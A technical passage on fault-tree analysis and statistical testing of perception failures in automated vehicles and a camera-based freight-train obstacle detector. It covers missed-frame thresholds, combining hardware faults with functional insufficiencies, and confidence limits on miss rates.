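Kramer and colleagues mention unknown dependencies between events as a general problem with fault trees, and their procedure includes a search for common causes. A team that discovers a link between fog and tunnels can merge the two into one condition with its own exposure and error rate. But a team that puts separate figures for fog and tunnels into the formula can get a result that is far too low and still call it an upper bound.

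The bound also holds only if the cut sets cover every way the hazard can arise in the scenario. If the lidar and cameras also miss the slower car one time in a million in good conditions, for reasons nobody has identified, this adds 10⁻⁶, four times the contribution of fog and tunnels. The keyword search should reduce this unknown part (Area 3 of ISO 21448), but it cannot show that nothing is left.

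### Probabilities per hour

Defining exposure as a probability per hour causes a separate problem. If fog occurs in one hour out of 100 and a tunnel in one out of 200, the product is the probability that both occur in the same hour, even if they are forty minutes apart, which only makes the bound too high. On a road with 20 tunnels an hour, the bound can be too low. The probability of meeting at least one tunnel in an hour is then 1, so with an error rate of 0.05 per entrance the formula gives 0.05. If errors at the 20 entrances are independent, the probability of at least one is actually 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

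Czarnecki and Kuwajima recommend measuring events, such as an approach to a stopped car, as a frequency per hour or per kilometre, and conditions that can last for any length of time as a share of driving time or distance. A product can then contain only one frequency, and its other factors must be shares or conditional probabilities.

Apart from the problem of dependence, the fog-and-tunnel example works if 0.01 is the share of driving time in fog, 0.005 is the number of tunnel entrances per hour, and P(Z) is the probability that a slower car cuts in at a given entrance. The result is then a rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 250 FIT, if P(Z) is 1, and 5 FIT if a slower car cuts in at one entrance in 50.

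### Missed frames as events

In an environment fault tree, the lidar either misses the slower car or doesn't, but a real detector examines many frames during an approach and may miss the car in some of them. Czarnecki, of the University of Waterloo, and Kuwajima, of the car parts supplier Denso, therefore include patterns of errors over time in the tree. They call the underlying model STEAM and the method of analysis MoSAFE.

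The analysis starts with the behaviour of the car and works back to the detector. In the main example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and should brake gently over 112.5 metres, stopping five metres short of it. An error interrupts the braking. If the interruptions total less than 1.97 seconds, no crash is possible according to the calculation, because the car can compensate by braking harder later. Above 3.57 seconds, the crash could be severe enough for class S3, the category for life-threatening injuries.

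They then ask which errors in each component could cause such an interruption. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker reports no vehicle ahead. The tracker reports none only after the detector has missed the vehicle in several frames in a row. At ten frames a second, the approach takes 150 frames, and a crash requires at least 19 misses. The basic event is therefore "the detector misses the vehicle in 19 or more of 150 frames". Because the tracker bridges short gaps, not every such pattern leads to a crash, so the probability of this event is an upper bound on the probability of a crash.

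This calculation is a good answer to NASA's warning that failures of degree are hard to put into a fault tree. It uses the physics of braking to set a threshold, which turns such a failure into an event that either happens or doesn't. It can also show which errors are mostly harmless. In the same example, a car that brakes at half the required strength throughout the approach still overshoots its stopping point by less than two metres.

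Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the example in a detailed simulator, using real driving software that detects objects from lidar data with a neural network. With settings that matched the simulated car, the calculation predicted that up to 16 missed frames in a row would be safe. They then made the detector miss between 23 and 27 frames at the worst possible moment and ran each case 100 times. No runs ended in a collision with 23 missed frames, but 17% did with 24, and all did with 27. The prediction was cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it lost sight of the vehicle ahead. The 100 runs without a collision don't prove that 23 missed frames are safe, because the collision probability could still be as high as about 3%.

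In the simulated scenario, the car stops within 56 frames, so the detector must keep the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 consecutive frames below a limit. A test report that gives only the share of missed frames is not enough to calculate this probability, which also depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose a detector misses 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of 24 or more in 56 is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the detector instead misses one vehicle in ten in every frame and never misses the others, the probability is 10⁻¹.

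### Whether the conditions need names

Kramer and colleagues want to identify the conditions that trigger an error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always possible and don't think it is necessary. A detector may miss a vehicle because of the background, image noise or some feature of the scene that nobody can describe. Proving that a particular condition caused the miss would require a second image that differs only in that condition, which may be impossible to produce.

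One proposal is to divide driving conditions into classes, for instance by vehicle type, road layout and weather, and to estimate from test data how often the dangerous error pattern occurs in each. Multiplying this probability by the frequency of the class gives a rate for that class, and adding the rates of all classes gives the total. Fog at a tunnel entrance can be a separate class, so analysts don't have to multiply the exposure to fog by the exposure to tunnels. The estimate for a class also includes errors with unknown causes if the test data contain them.

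This requires much more data. Five kinds of weather, four of light, six road layouts and ten types of object already make 1,200 classes, and each class needs enough test drives for an estimate. Foggy tunnel entrances will be among the classes with the least data. The two approaches therefore complement each other. Czarnecki and Kuwajima themselves suggest using lists of known triggering conditions to decide how to divide up the classes and which test data to collect.

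Their method doesn't solve the problem of parallel sensors either. The main example has a single detector, and their safety argument template treats failures of different components as mutually exclusive. They say engineers have to model simultaneous failures explicitly if safety depends on redundancy.

### How the trees were used and checked

In ENABLE-S3, a European research project on testing automated systems, Schönemann and colleagues used their tree to write requirements for valet parking. Kramer and colleagues developed theirs with German carmakers and suppliers, but applied it to the Highway Chauffeur, a concept rather than a product. Their tree was meant to provide test scenarios and required error rates. For further examples, they refer readers to a German technical report by Böde, Büker and colleagues (2019), *Identifikation und Quantifizierung von Automationsrisiken für hochautomatisierte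 Fahrfunktionen*. Czarnecki and Kuwajima intended their results as evidence in a safety case. They modelled six driving scenarios and compared one, the interrupted braking, with real driving software.

None of the three teams compared the probabilities in a tree with road data, and Schönemann and colleagues had no probabilities. Kramer and colleagues showed that people could carry out their procedure, but wrote that its ability to find hazards could only be judged later, for example from hazard rates in real traffic. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulator closely reproduced the braking of a real car on a test track, which supports the 24-frame threshold but not any estimate of how often a detector reaches it.

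Speh and colleagues suggested a more modest check that doesn't need a large fleet. Testers would take an automated system with a known weakness and see whether the scenario meant to reveal it does so. This would test the tree's structure but not its numbers.

Kramer and colleagues planned to combine their expert analysis with data in PEGASUS's successor projects. In one of these, VVM, researchers set out to identify the factors associated with critical traffic situations and the causal relations behind them (Galbas, 2020). Christian Neurohr, one of Kramer's co-authors, continued this work with Lukas Westhofen, and they reported on it in *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (2023). Traffic data can show how often a slower car cuts in at a foggy tunnel entrance, but finding out how often a particular lidar and camera would miss it requires tests of the sensors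 and the networks behind them.

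## Hardware faults and functional insufficiencies under one top event

Kramer and colleagues removed the hardware faults from their tree before calculating anything. But a pedestrian is in the same danger whether the camera is dead or the detector fails in a low sun, and a company that sets one limit for collisions eventually has to count both causes toward it. Separate analyses can also overlook combinations, such as a car with a dead radar driving into a low sun, because engineers studying hardware faults assume that the detector performs well, while those studying insufficiencies assume that the hardware works.

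In the small fault tree with invented numbers, that combination adds almost nothing to the probability of the top event, because a working radar misses one pedestrian in a hundred and the radar is out of service far less often than that. The combination matters more when the second channel rarely misses anything while it works, because hardware faults then cause a larger share of its failures.

Hardware faults and functional insufficiencies are difficult to combine in a single tree because they behave differently over time. A hardware fault has a rate per hour and persists until a self-test or a mechanic finds it. A misdetection has a probability per encounter, and the weakness behind it shows only while a triggering condition, such as low sun, lasts. After sunset, the detector works again without repair.

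### Converting both causes to one unit

An analyst can express the rates of both causes in missed pedestrians per hour. This example uses invented numbers and assumes that the camera is the only sensor. Camera faults occur at a rate of 10 FIT, and each goes undetected for one hour. The car encounters a pedestrian 0.02 times per hour, or once every 50 hours. The sun is low in 1% of encounters, and the detector's error rate in those encounters is 10⁻³.

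| | Camera fault | Misdetection in a low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at a given encounter | 10⁻⁸ per hour × 1 hour = 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Multiplied by 0.02 encounters per hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| In FIT | 0.2 | 200 |

The low sun contributes a thousand times more than the camera fault. This ratio depends on how quickly the car finds the fault. If the fault went unnoticed for 1,000 hours, perhaps three years of ordinary driving, the two contributions would be equal. The amount of traffic doesn't affect the ratio, because both columns contain the same 0.02.

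The 1% has to be a share of encounters, not of driving time. If low sun occurs in 1% of driving time but coincides with the walk to school, it might be present in 3% of encounters, which would triple its contribution.

For a cut set that contains both a hardware fault and a functional insufficiency, the analyst multiplies their two probabilities and then multiplies once by the encounter rate, because a product can contain only one frequency.

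Hardware faults also complicate the calculation because they persist. At ten encounters an hour, the same calculation gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for the camera fault, ten times the camera's failure rate, because a dead camera misses all ten pedestrians in that hour and the result counts each of them. That figure is correct for missed pedestrians, but if the top event is a collision, after which the car stops, each fault can cause at most one collision, so the contribution cannot exceed 10⁻⁸ per hour. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the tree counts missed pedestrians or collisions before adding the contributions.

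### Trees built from components

*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a 2023 conference presentation by Siemens engineer Marc Zeller, describes a way to combine both kinds of cause in one model. The method extends component fault trees, which date from 2003. In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree with ports. An input port lists the failures that can arrive from other components, and an output port lists those that the component can pass on. Engineers connect the ports to match the connections between the real components. The result contains the same information as an ordinary fault tree, but different experts can draw the parts and reuse them in other projects.

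Zeller's component fault and deficiency trees add deficiencies and measures to the fault tree. A deficiency is a weakness together with the triggering condition that activates it. A measure, such as a monitor, mitigates a failure or a deficiency. According to *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), a patent on the method, misclassifying a stop sign is a deficiency of the algorithm, not a failure of the system. Developers could mitigate it with more training data or a second camera.

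In the patent's example of a single component, an OR gate joins an internal hardware failure to a deficiency of the learning algorithm, and an AND gate connects the result to a monitor. Adapted to a pedestrian detector, it might look like this:

- Output port: the pedestrian is missing from the object list (AND gate)
  - The monitor does not catch the error (measure)
  - The detector does not report the pedestrian (OR gate)
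    - Input port: no usable image arrives from the camera
    - The detector's processor has a hardware fault (failure)
    - The network misses the pedestrian in a low sun (deficiency)

Whatever the cause, the output port passes the same failure, "pedestrian missing", to the next component, sensor fusion. The engineer who draws the fault tree for sensor fusion needs to consider only what happens when a pedestrian is missing from one channel. The minimal cut sets of the complete tree still show which hardware faults and deficiencies can cause the failure.

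This is a sensible way to organise the work, but analysts still have to convert the inputs of the OR gate to one unit before any calculation. They also need to place the monitor carefully, because one that recognises unusual images may catch many of the network's errors but few processor faults. A single figure for its effectiveness would then be wrong for at least one of the two.

Combining a weakness and its triggering condition in one event can also hide a common cause. If fog is part of a camera deficiency in one component and a lidar deficiency in another, the deficiencies are modeled as independent unless the analyst links them. The patent allows such links, which it calls common cause deficiencies, but an engineer still has to notice that fog contributes to both deficiencies. Zeller acknowledges that modeling the weakness and the condition separately is sometimes better, as environment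 fault trees do with inhibit gates.

Zeller's example is PANORover, a small vehicle that brakes automatically to avoid collisions. It measures distance with ultrasonic sensors and detects pedestrians with a camera and YOLO, a widely used neural-network object detector. The team considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop, so they covered both missed pedestrians and false detections. They drew an element for every component, from the actuators back to the sensors, and used the minimal cut sets to find missing mitigations.

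The example has no probabilities. According to the patent, engineers can assign a probability to a deficiency as they would to a hardware fault, and then calculate the probability of the hazard with the usual algorithms. But Zeller listed quantifying deficiencies as an open problem for which no approach was available yet, and suggested Bayesian networks as a possible solution.

Zeller also planned to use the trees in safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) report in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the project based its safety argument on a list of known concerns about AI, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. The team set requirements they could check for each concern, and relied on expert judgement where they could not work out how much a concern affected the train's safety. A probability for a deficiency would have to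 cover both corner cases and uncertainty, but the team could not show that the obstacle detector was reliable in corner cases and did not address the concern about uncertainty.

*SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) proposes using fuzzy logic to link triggering conditions to insufficiencies, as an alternative to fault trees and Bayesian networks. Fuzzy logic may suit causes that are matters of degree, but the result still depends on the figures the analyst enters.

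### Rates taken from a target

A supplier often develops a component without knowing the whole car. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that ISO 21448 then allows the supplier to assume a permitted rate for the component's insufficiencies, provided that it documents the assumption. This rate is a requirement that limits how often the component may fail, so the actual failure rate still has to be determined.

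The distinction is important for two fault trees in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Ottawa. Both trees are quantified and combine faults with insufficiencies. The first has a collision as its top event and 29 basic events, ranging from failed cameras to cyberattacks. Dai and Kantarci (2025) published this part of the work as a preprint, *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

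Dai and Kantarci started from 100 FIT, the hardware target for ASIL B. They acknowledge that this target applies to random hardware failures and that they use it only "notionally" for the whole system. They assigned rates to the basic events at random, keeping the total at 100 FIT, and converted the rates into probabilities over 10,000 hours of operation. They then turned the tree into a Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of each event depends on its direct causes. Analysts can also use such a network to infer the likely causes of an observed failure.

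As a check, they compared the probability of a collision in the tree and the network. Both gave 0.001, which was the target they had started with (100 FIT over 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁷ × 10⁴). The agreement shows that they converted the tree correctly, but it isn't evidence of how often a car would crash.

The thesis's main result is that perception failures contribute most to the risk of collision, at 46.06 FIT. This figure is the sum of the rates of eight perception events, including missed objects (6.46 FIT), misclassified objects (6.56 FIT), ghost detections, lost tracks and errors in the car's own position. The thesis's introduction can give the impression that the figure covers only missed and misclassified objects.

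Perception comes first largely because it has the most basic events in the tree. Eighteen basic events can each cause a collision on their own, and eight of these belong to perception. Dividing 100 FIT equally among the eighteen would give perception 44.4 FIT, close to the published result. If Dai and Kantarci had divided brake failure into eight events and perception into three, the motion controls would probably have come first.

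They present the rates as targets for designers, which would be a legitimate use, but a random division is a poor way to set targets because it ignores how difficult each one is to meet. The rates also cannot count as evidence about a detector, since no detector was involved. A detector that missed every second pedestrian would have been as likely to receive 6.46 FIT as one that missed none.

Dai's second tree, in chapter 4 of the thesis, is more closely connected to a real detector. The top event is a failure of object detection, and the causes include weather, occlusion (when something hides part or all of an object), weaknesses in sensor fusion and sensor faults. To set the starting probabilities, Dai combined tests of a neural detector called PointPillars on the KITTI driving data set with published literature and expert judgement, but doesn't break the probabilities down by source. KITTI's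 labels record how much of each object is hidden but not the weather, so the weather figures presumably came from the literature or the experts.

Dai then assumed that detection had failed and let the network update the probability of each cause.

| Cause | Before | Given a detection failure | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 49.50% | 58.72% | 19% |
| Adverse weather | 37.78% | 45.76% | 21% |
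| Weakness in the fusion algorithm | 18.02% | 23.89% | 33% |
| Failure to detect an object | 12.81% | 17.30% | 35% |

Dai concludes that weather and occlusion are the most significant contributors. In this model, the weather is adverse in 45.76% of detection failures. This figure is neither the probability that detection fails in bad weather nor the share of failures that bad weather causes. Weather and occlusion have the highest probabilities after the update mainly because they had the highest before it. The probabilities of the other two causes in the table increased by a larger factor.

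A more serious problem is that the tree treats several events, including weather and occlusion, as each sufficient to make detection fail, so it has no conditional error rate for them. If every occlusion leads to a failure, Bayes' rule gives the overall probability of failure as 49.50 / 58.72, or 84%. The same calculation for weather gives 83%, and no usable detector fails that often. Dai extended the network with further dependencies and learned probabilities, which may have relaxed the rule that each event alone causes failure. In that case, readers need the conditional error rates to interpret the results.

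The thesis also gives two very different figures for a missed object, 6.46 FIT in the first tree and 12.81% in the second. If both described the same dangerous event, the car would have to encounter an object only once in about 20 million hours. Many of the misses behind the 12.81% would be harmless in traffic, but that can't explain such a large gap. The figures differ so much because the 6.46 FIT comes from a target and the 12.81% comes partly from a detector.

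### Six channels on a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, worked in the opposite direction, upwards from a probability of error for each channel. They studied an unstaffed freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h and uses only cameras to detect obstacles. The top event is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. They consider up to 10⁻⁷ such events per hour tolerable, partly because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

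The system has three modules, each with two channels. One channel uses a neural network and the other uses conventional image processing, with separate cameras, processors and power supplies. If either channel reports an obstacle, the module does too. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so it continues towards an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

The fault tree for a module includes both hardware faults and perception errors. It covers cases where the two channels fail together, and cases where they disagree and the voter, which compares them, mishandles the disagreement. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that strict development has removed all other design errors from the hardware and software. They use the tree to check that their analysis is complete, and calculate the probabilities with a Markov model, which describes how a system moves between states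 at given rates.

Their calculation converts encounters to hours in the same way as the invented example above. They assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles and that the train meets an obstacle or degraded images twice a day:

- one module: 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 per encounter
- all three modules: 0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter
- hazard rate: 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ × 2/24 ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

The result is almost 300 times lower than the tolerable rate. The paper reports a rate of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its own inputs give 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The discrepancy doesn't affect the final result. Sensor and voter faults contribute little to the total, as in the invented example with the camera fault and the low sun.

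Gleirscher and colleagues based the 4% on published reports, which suggested that neither type of channel could yet achieve an error rate below 2%, and did not measure it on the proposed system. They propose a statistical test for obtaining a figure. Engineers would first divide obstacle images into classes whose members the network treats alike, then draw random images from a large database until every class had appeared. Next, they would suppose there is one more class, which the network fails to recognise, and calculate how many draws it would take to find it. If it didn't appear, they could conclude with a stated confidence that no such class exists above a certain frequency. That frequency depends on the number of images, and the conclusion holds for real tracks only if the database resembles them.

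Even a much worse detector, in which each channel missed 10% of obstacles, would stay within the limit, with a hazard rate of 0.1⁶ × 2/24, or about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The result depends less on the quality of the channels than on the assumption that they fail independently. If all six missed the same obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, perhaps because it was dark and low on the track, the rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about 800 times the limit. To stay within the limit, all six could miss the same obstacle at most once in about 830,000 encounters.

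Gleirscher and colleagues propose a check on the channels' independence. For each image, they would identify the pixels that determined each channel's decision and test statistically whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they were, the engineers would retrain the network or change its structure. The test would reveal channels that rely on the same features, but two channels could use pixels from different parts of a dark obstacle and both miss it. Multiplying the channels' error probabilities is justified only if their errors are independent, which the test doesn't establish. Fog, snow and sandstorms affect all the cameras, but Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel in a module to detect that its images are degraded and stop the train.

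The European railway standard EN 50129 accepts this use of redundancy only against random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues propose certification under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that allows for errors from imperfect machine learning. The design would pose a further problem in cars, because a false alarm from any of the six channels triggers a stop. Stopping a train causes a delay but is usually safe, whereas a car on a motorway would brake whenever any channel reported an object that wasn't there.

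## How low a misdetection rate test data can support

Gleirscher and colleagues took the 4% error rate for their train's channels from published reports. A team with a working detector can instead test it and count the misses. But a detector good enough for a car misses so rarely that the test may contain no misses. A test of 1,000 encounters without a miss makes high miss probabilities implausible, though it doesn't show that the probability is zero.

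### Tests without a miss

Suppose a detector misses the pedestrian with the same probability p in every encounter, and the encounters are independent. The probability of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For 1,000 encounters, that is 37% if p is 10⁻³ and 5% if p is 3 × 10⁻³. The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which a clean test would have had a probability of only 5%:

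(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. A test of 1,000 encounters with no misdetections therefore supports an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻³ on the misdetection rate.

The formula requires 6 million encounters without a miss to support a target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter, the order of magnitude that BMW worked with for its first Level 3 system. At ten encounters an hour, 100 cars that each drive eight hours a day would need about two years. If the target applies only to encounters when the sun is low, and these make up 1% of the total, the same cars would need about 200 years.

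A detector that only just meets the target has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 6 million encounters without a miss. To have a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a true miss rate of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, 28 times lower than the target.

### Limits and averages

If the detector misses k pedestrians in n encounters, the Clopper–Pearson limit, named after two statisticians, extends the same idea. It is the value of p at which k or fewer misses would have had a probability of 5%:

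Σ (i from 0 to k) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of n. When misses are rare, the limit is about 3.0/n for no misses, 4.7/n for one and 6.3/n for two. A single miss therefore raises the number of encounters needed to support a misdetection rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ from 6 million to about 9.5 million.

Bayesian statistics treats p as uncertain. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes their beliefs about p before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior distribution. Werling and colleagues use a uniform prior, in which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The posterior is then a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1 and mean (k + 1)/(n + 2).

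In the paper's illustrative example, testers re-enact a rare hazard 1,000 times on a track, and three sensor channels miss the object zero, one and two times.

| Misses in 1,000 encounters | Observed share | Posterior mean | 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.3 × 10⁻³ |

In one place, the paper misprints the three means as a tenth of their correct values. For failures that can happen at any time, Werling and colleagues estimate the failure rate as (k + 1)/T, where k is the number of failures and T is the hours of testing. With no lane-keeping failures in 2,000 hours, the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the 95% upper limit is three times as high.

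A target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ requires 2 million clean encounters if the posterior mean has to meet it, and 6 million if the 95% upper limit does. The limit requires more because it allows only a 5% probability that the true miss rate is above the target, and after 2 million clean encounters the uniform prior still leaves a 37% probability. Using a uniform prior instead of classical statistics barely changes the limit. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how many failure-free miles a car needs for a 95% claim, and the classical and uniform-prior answers differed by one mile.

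The mean is the probability of a miss in the next encounter, so it suits a fault tree that predicts how many collisions to expect. The limit is better for a claim that the detector meets its target. But when a test contains no misses, the mean depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for analysts who want to assume little, gives more weight to values of p near 0 and 1. It halves the mean, so 1 million encounters without a miss would be enough. A safety case that reports only the mean should also state the prior and the number of encounters.

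### Frames and encounters

A camera that records each encounter for two seconds at 30 frames a second produces 60,000 frames in 1,000 encounters. The 60 frames from one encounter are not independent. They show the same pedestrian in the same coat in front of the same wall, so a detector that misses the pedestrian in one frame will probably do so in the next. Even if the detector finds the pedestrian in all 60,000 frames, the data therefore don't support an upper limit of 3/60,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁵, on the misdetection rate, because that calculation assumes independent frames.

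The effective sample size corrects for this. It is the number of independent trials that would provide as much information as the correlated ones. For N encounters of m frames each, where any two frames from the same encounter have correlation ρ:

effective sample size = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the measured miss rate. When misses are rare, ρ is roughly the probability that the detector misses in one frame given that it missed in another frame of the same encounter. With ρ = 0.9, the 60,000 frames are equivalent to 60,000 / 54.1, or about 1,100, independent trials.

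| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | 95% limit per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 8,700 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 0.9 | 1,100 | 2.7 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the apparent advantage of counting frames. A test without misses also can't be used to estimate ρ, because it has no misses that could cluster. Using the formula with a binomial limit is an approximation. Counting each encounter once is the safe choice, and it gives the same result as assuming ρ = 1.

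Encounters can be correlated too. If a team films its 1,000 encounters on 20 afternoons, 50 on each, and encounters on the same afternoon have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to about 170 independent trials by the same formula, and the limit rises to almost 2%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, account for dependence by adding a second unknown to the Bayesian model, the probability that a run of the software fails when the previous run has failed.

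The miss rate per frame sets an upper bound on the failure rate per encounter, but does not determine it, because misses cluster. Suppose the detector misses one frame in 1,000, and the car fails to brake in time if the detector misses at least 20 of the 60 frames in an encounter. In the worst case, every missed frame belongs to an encounter with exactly 20 misses, which gives 60 × 10⁻³ / 20, or 3 × 10⁻³ failures per encounter. For a less pessimistic figure, engineers can decide in advance which pattern of misses counts as a failed encounter, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima did, and then count failed encounters directly.

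### Errors in the reference data

To count misses, testers need to know where the pedestrians were. They usually rely on labels that people or other software add to the recordings, and the labels also contain errors.

The dangerous labelling error is a pedestrian missing from both the labels and the detector's output. Suppose a detector misses ten pedestrians in a million encounters, all of them in dark clothes at night. The labellers work from the same camera images and overlook eight of the ten. The team therefore counts two misses and calculates a 95% upper limit on the miss rate of 6.3 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the detector's actual miss rate in the test, 10⁻⁵.

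The opposite error makes the detector look worse than it is. If one label in 100,000 marks a figure on a poster as a pedestrian, a perfect detector would still appear to miss about 60 pedestrians in 6 million encounters. People can review those 60 cases and correct the labels. But they have no reason to review a recording in which neither the labels nor the detector marks a pedestrian.

If the labels might omit the pedestrian in a share u of encounters, and the detector might have missed all of those pedestrians, the limit on the miss rate has to rise by about u. To support a target of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the team would have to show that u is smaller than that, for instance by comparing the labels with a separate lidar reference. That comparison would also need millions of encounters, so the quality of the labels can determine the lowest miss rate the team can demonstrate, however good its detector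 is.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe another difficulty with a safety monitor that can override the car's planned path. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Judging whether it was needed requires a simulation of what the car would have done otherwise. Their statistical model assumes that these judgements are correct.

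### Repeated use of one test set

A 5% chance of passing a bad detector applies to a single test. If a team tests 20 versions, all exactly at the limit, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the team can allow each version only a 0.05/20 chance of passing. This only doubles the number of encounters each clean test needs, from 3/p to 6/p.

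The correction is valid only if the developers learn nothing from the test set except that a version failed. If they look at the missed pedestrians and add similar images to the training data, the next version may pass because it handles those particular cases, and its clean result is then weak evidence of how it handles new ones. Werling and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the developers' access to the validation data, so that the data can't influence the design even indirectly.

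### Splitting the data by condition

Test results apply only to the mix of conditions in the test. A detector that misses nobody in 6 million encounters on summer afternoons may still fail in fog. Werling and colleagues recommend splitting the data wherever several channels share a cause of failure and estimating a separate miss rate for each subset. An analyst needs the same split for an inhibit gate, because the gate's conditional error rate applies to one triggering condition.

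However, splitting the encounters by condition raises the limit for each condition, because each has fewer encounters. If 1% of the 6 million encounters have a low sun, that condition has only 60,000, and its limit is 5 × 10⁻⁵, a hundred times higher than for the whole set.

Dividing the data does more harm when the analyst recombines the results. Suppose the 6 million clean encounters are split evenly among 1,200 classes of weather, light, road layout and object type, as in the earlier example, so that each class contains 5,000. Suppose also that the classes are equally common on the road. The limit for each class is 6 × 10⁻⁴, so the average of the limits is also 6 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the undivided data. The posterior mean has the same problem. A uniform prior in effect adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary detection to the data, so using it separately in every class adds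 1,200 imaginary misses and raises the combined estimate from 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

If the test contains the classes in the same proportions as the road, the analyst can pool the data to estimate the overall rate and use the classes only to look for weaknesses. Separate estimates are more useful when the team collects extra data for a rare condition. If the team stages 30,000 low-sun encounters on a test track and records no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate in low sun is 10⁻⁴. If the sun is low in 1% of encounters on the road, low sun contributes at most 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter. Collecting 30,000 low-sun encounters in ordinary traffic would have required 3 million encounters in total. The size of this reduction depends on the 1% figure, which is also an estimate with some error.

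### What testing cannot show

Butler and Finelli examined the limits of testing software in general in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered aircraft systems that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before failing. On average, testers would wait more than a million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

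Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from a program's improvement as developers fix bugs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But each successive bug causes failures less often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

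They allowed one exception for systems that rarely have to act and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system has to respond once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls process at least ten inputs a second. A pedestrian detector also processes many frames a second, but encounters with pedestrians are much rarer, and a computer can replay recorded ones quickly. The number of different encounters the team has recorded and labelled then limits the test.

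Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would first have to see the program run for a billion hours without failure.

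Strong prior evidence could shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini found such evidence hard to obtain. If a company's development method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all n of its past projects, the probability that the next project also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming no prior opinion. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short of the required reliability. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones.

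IEC 61508, the industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

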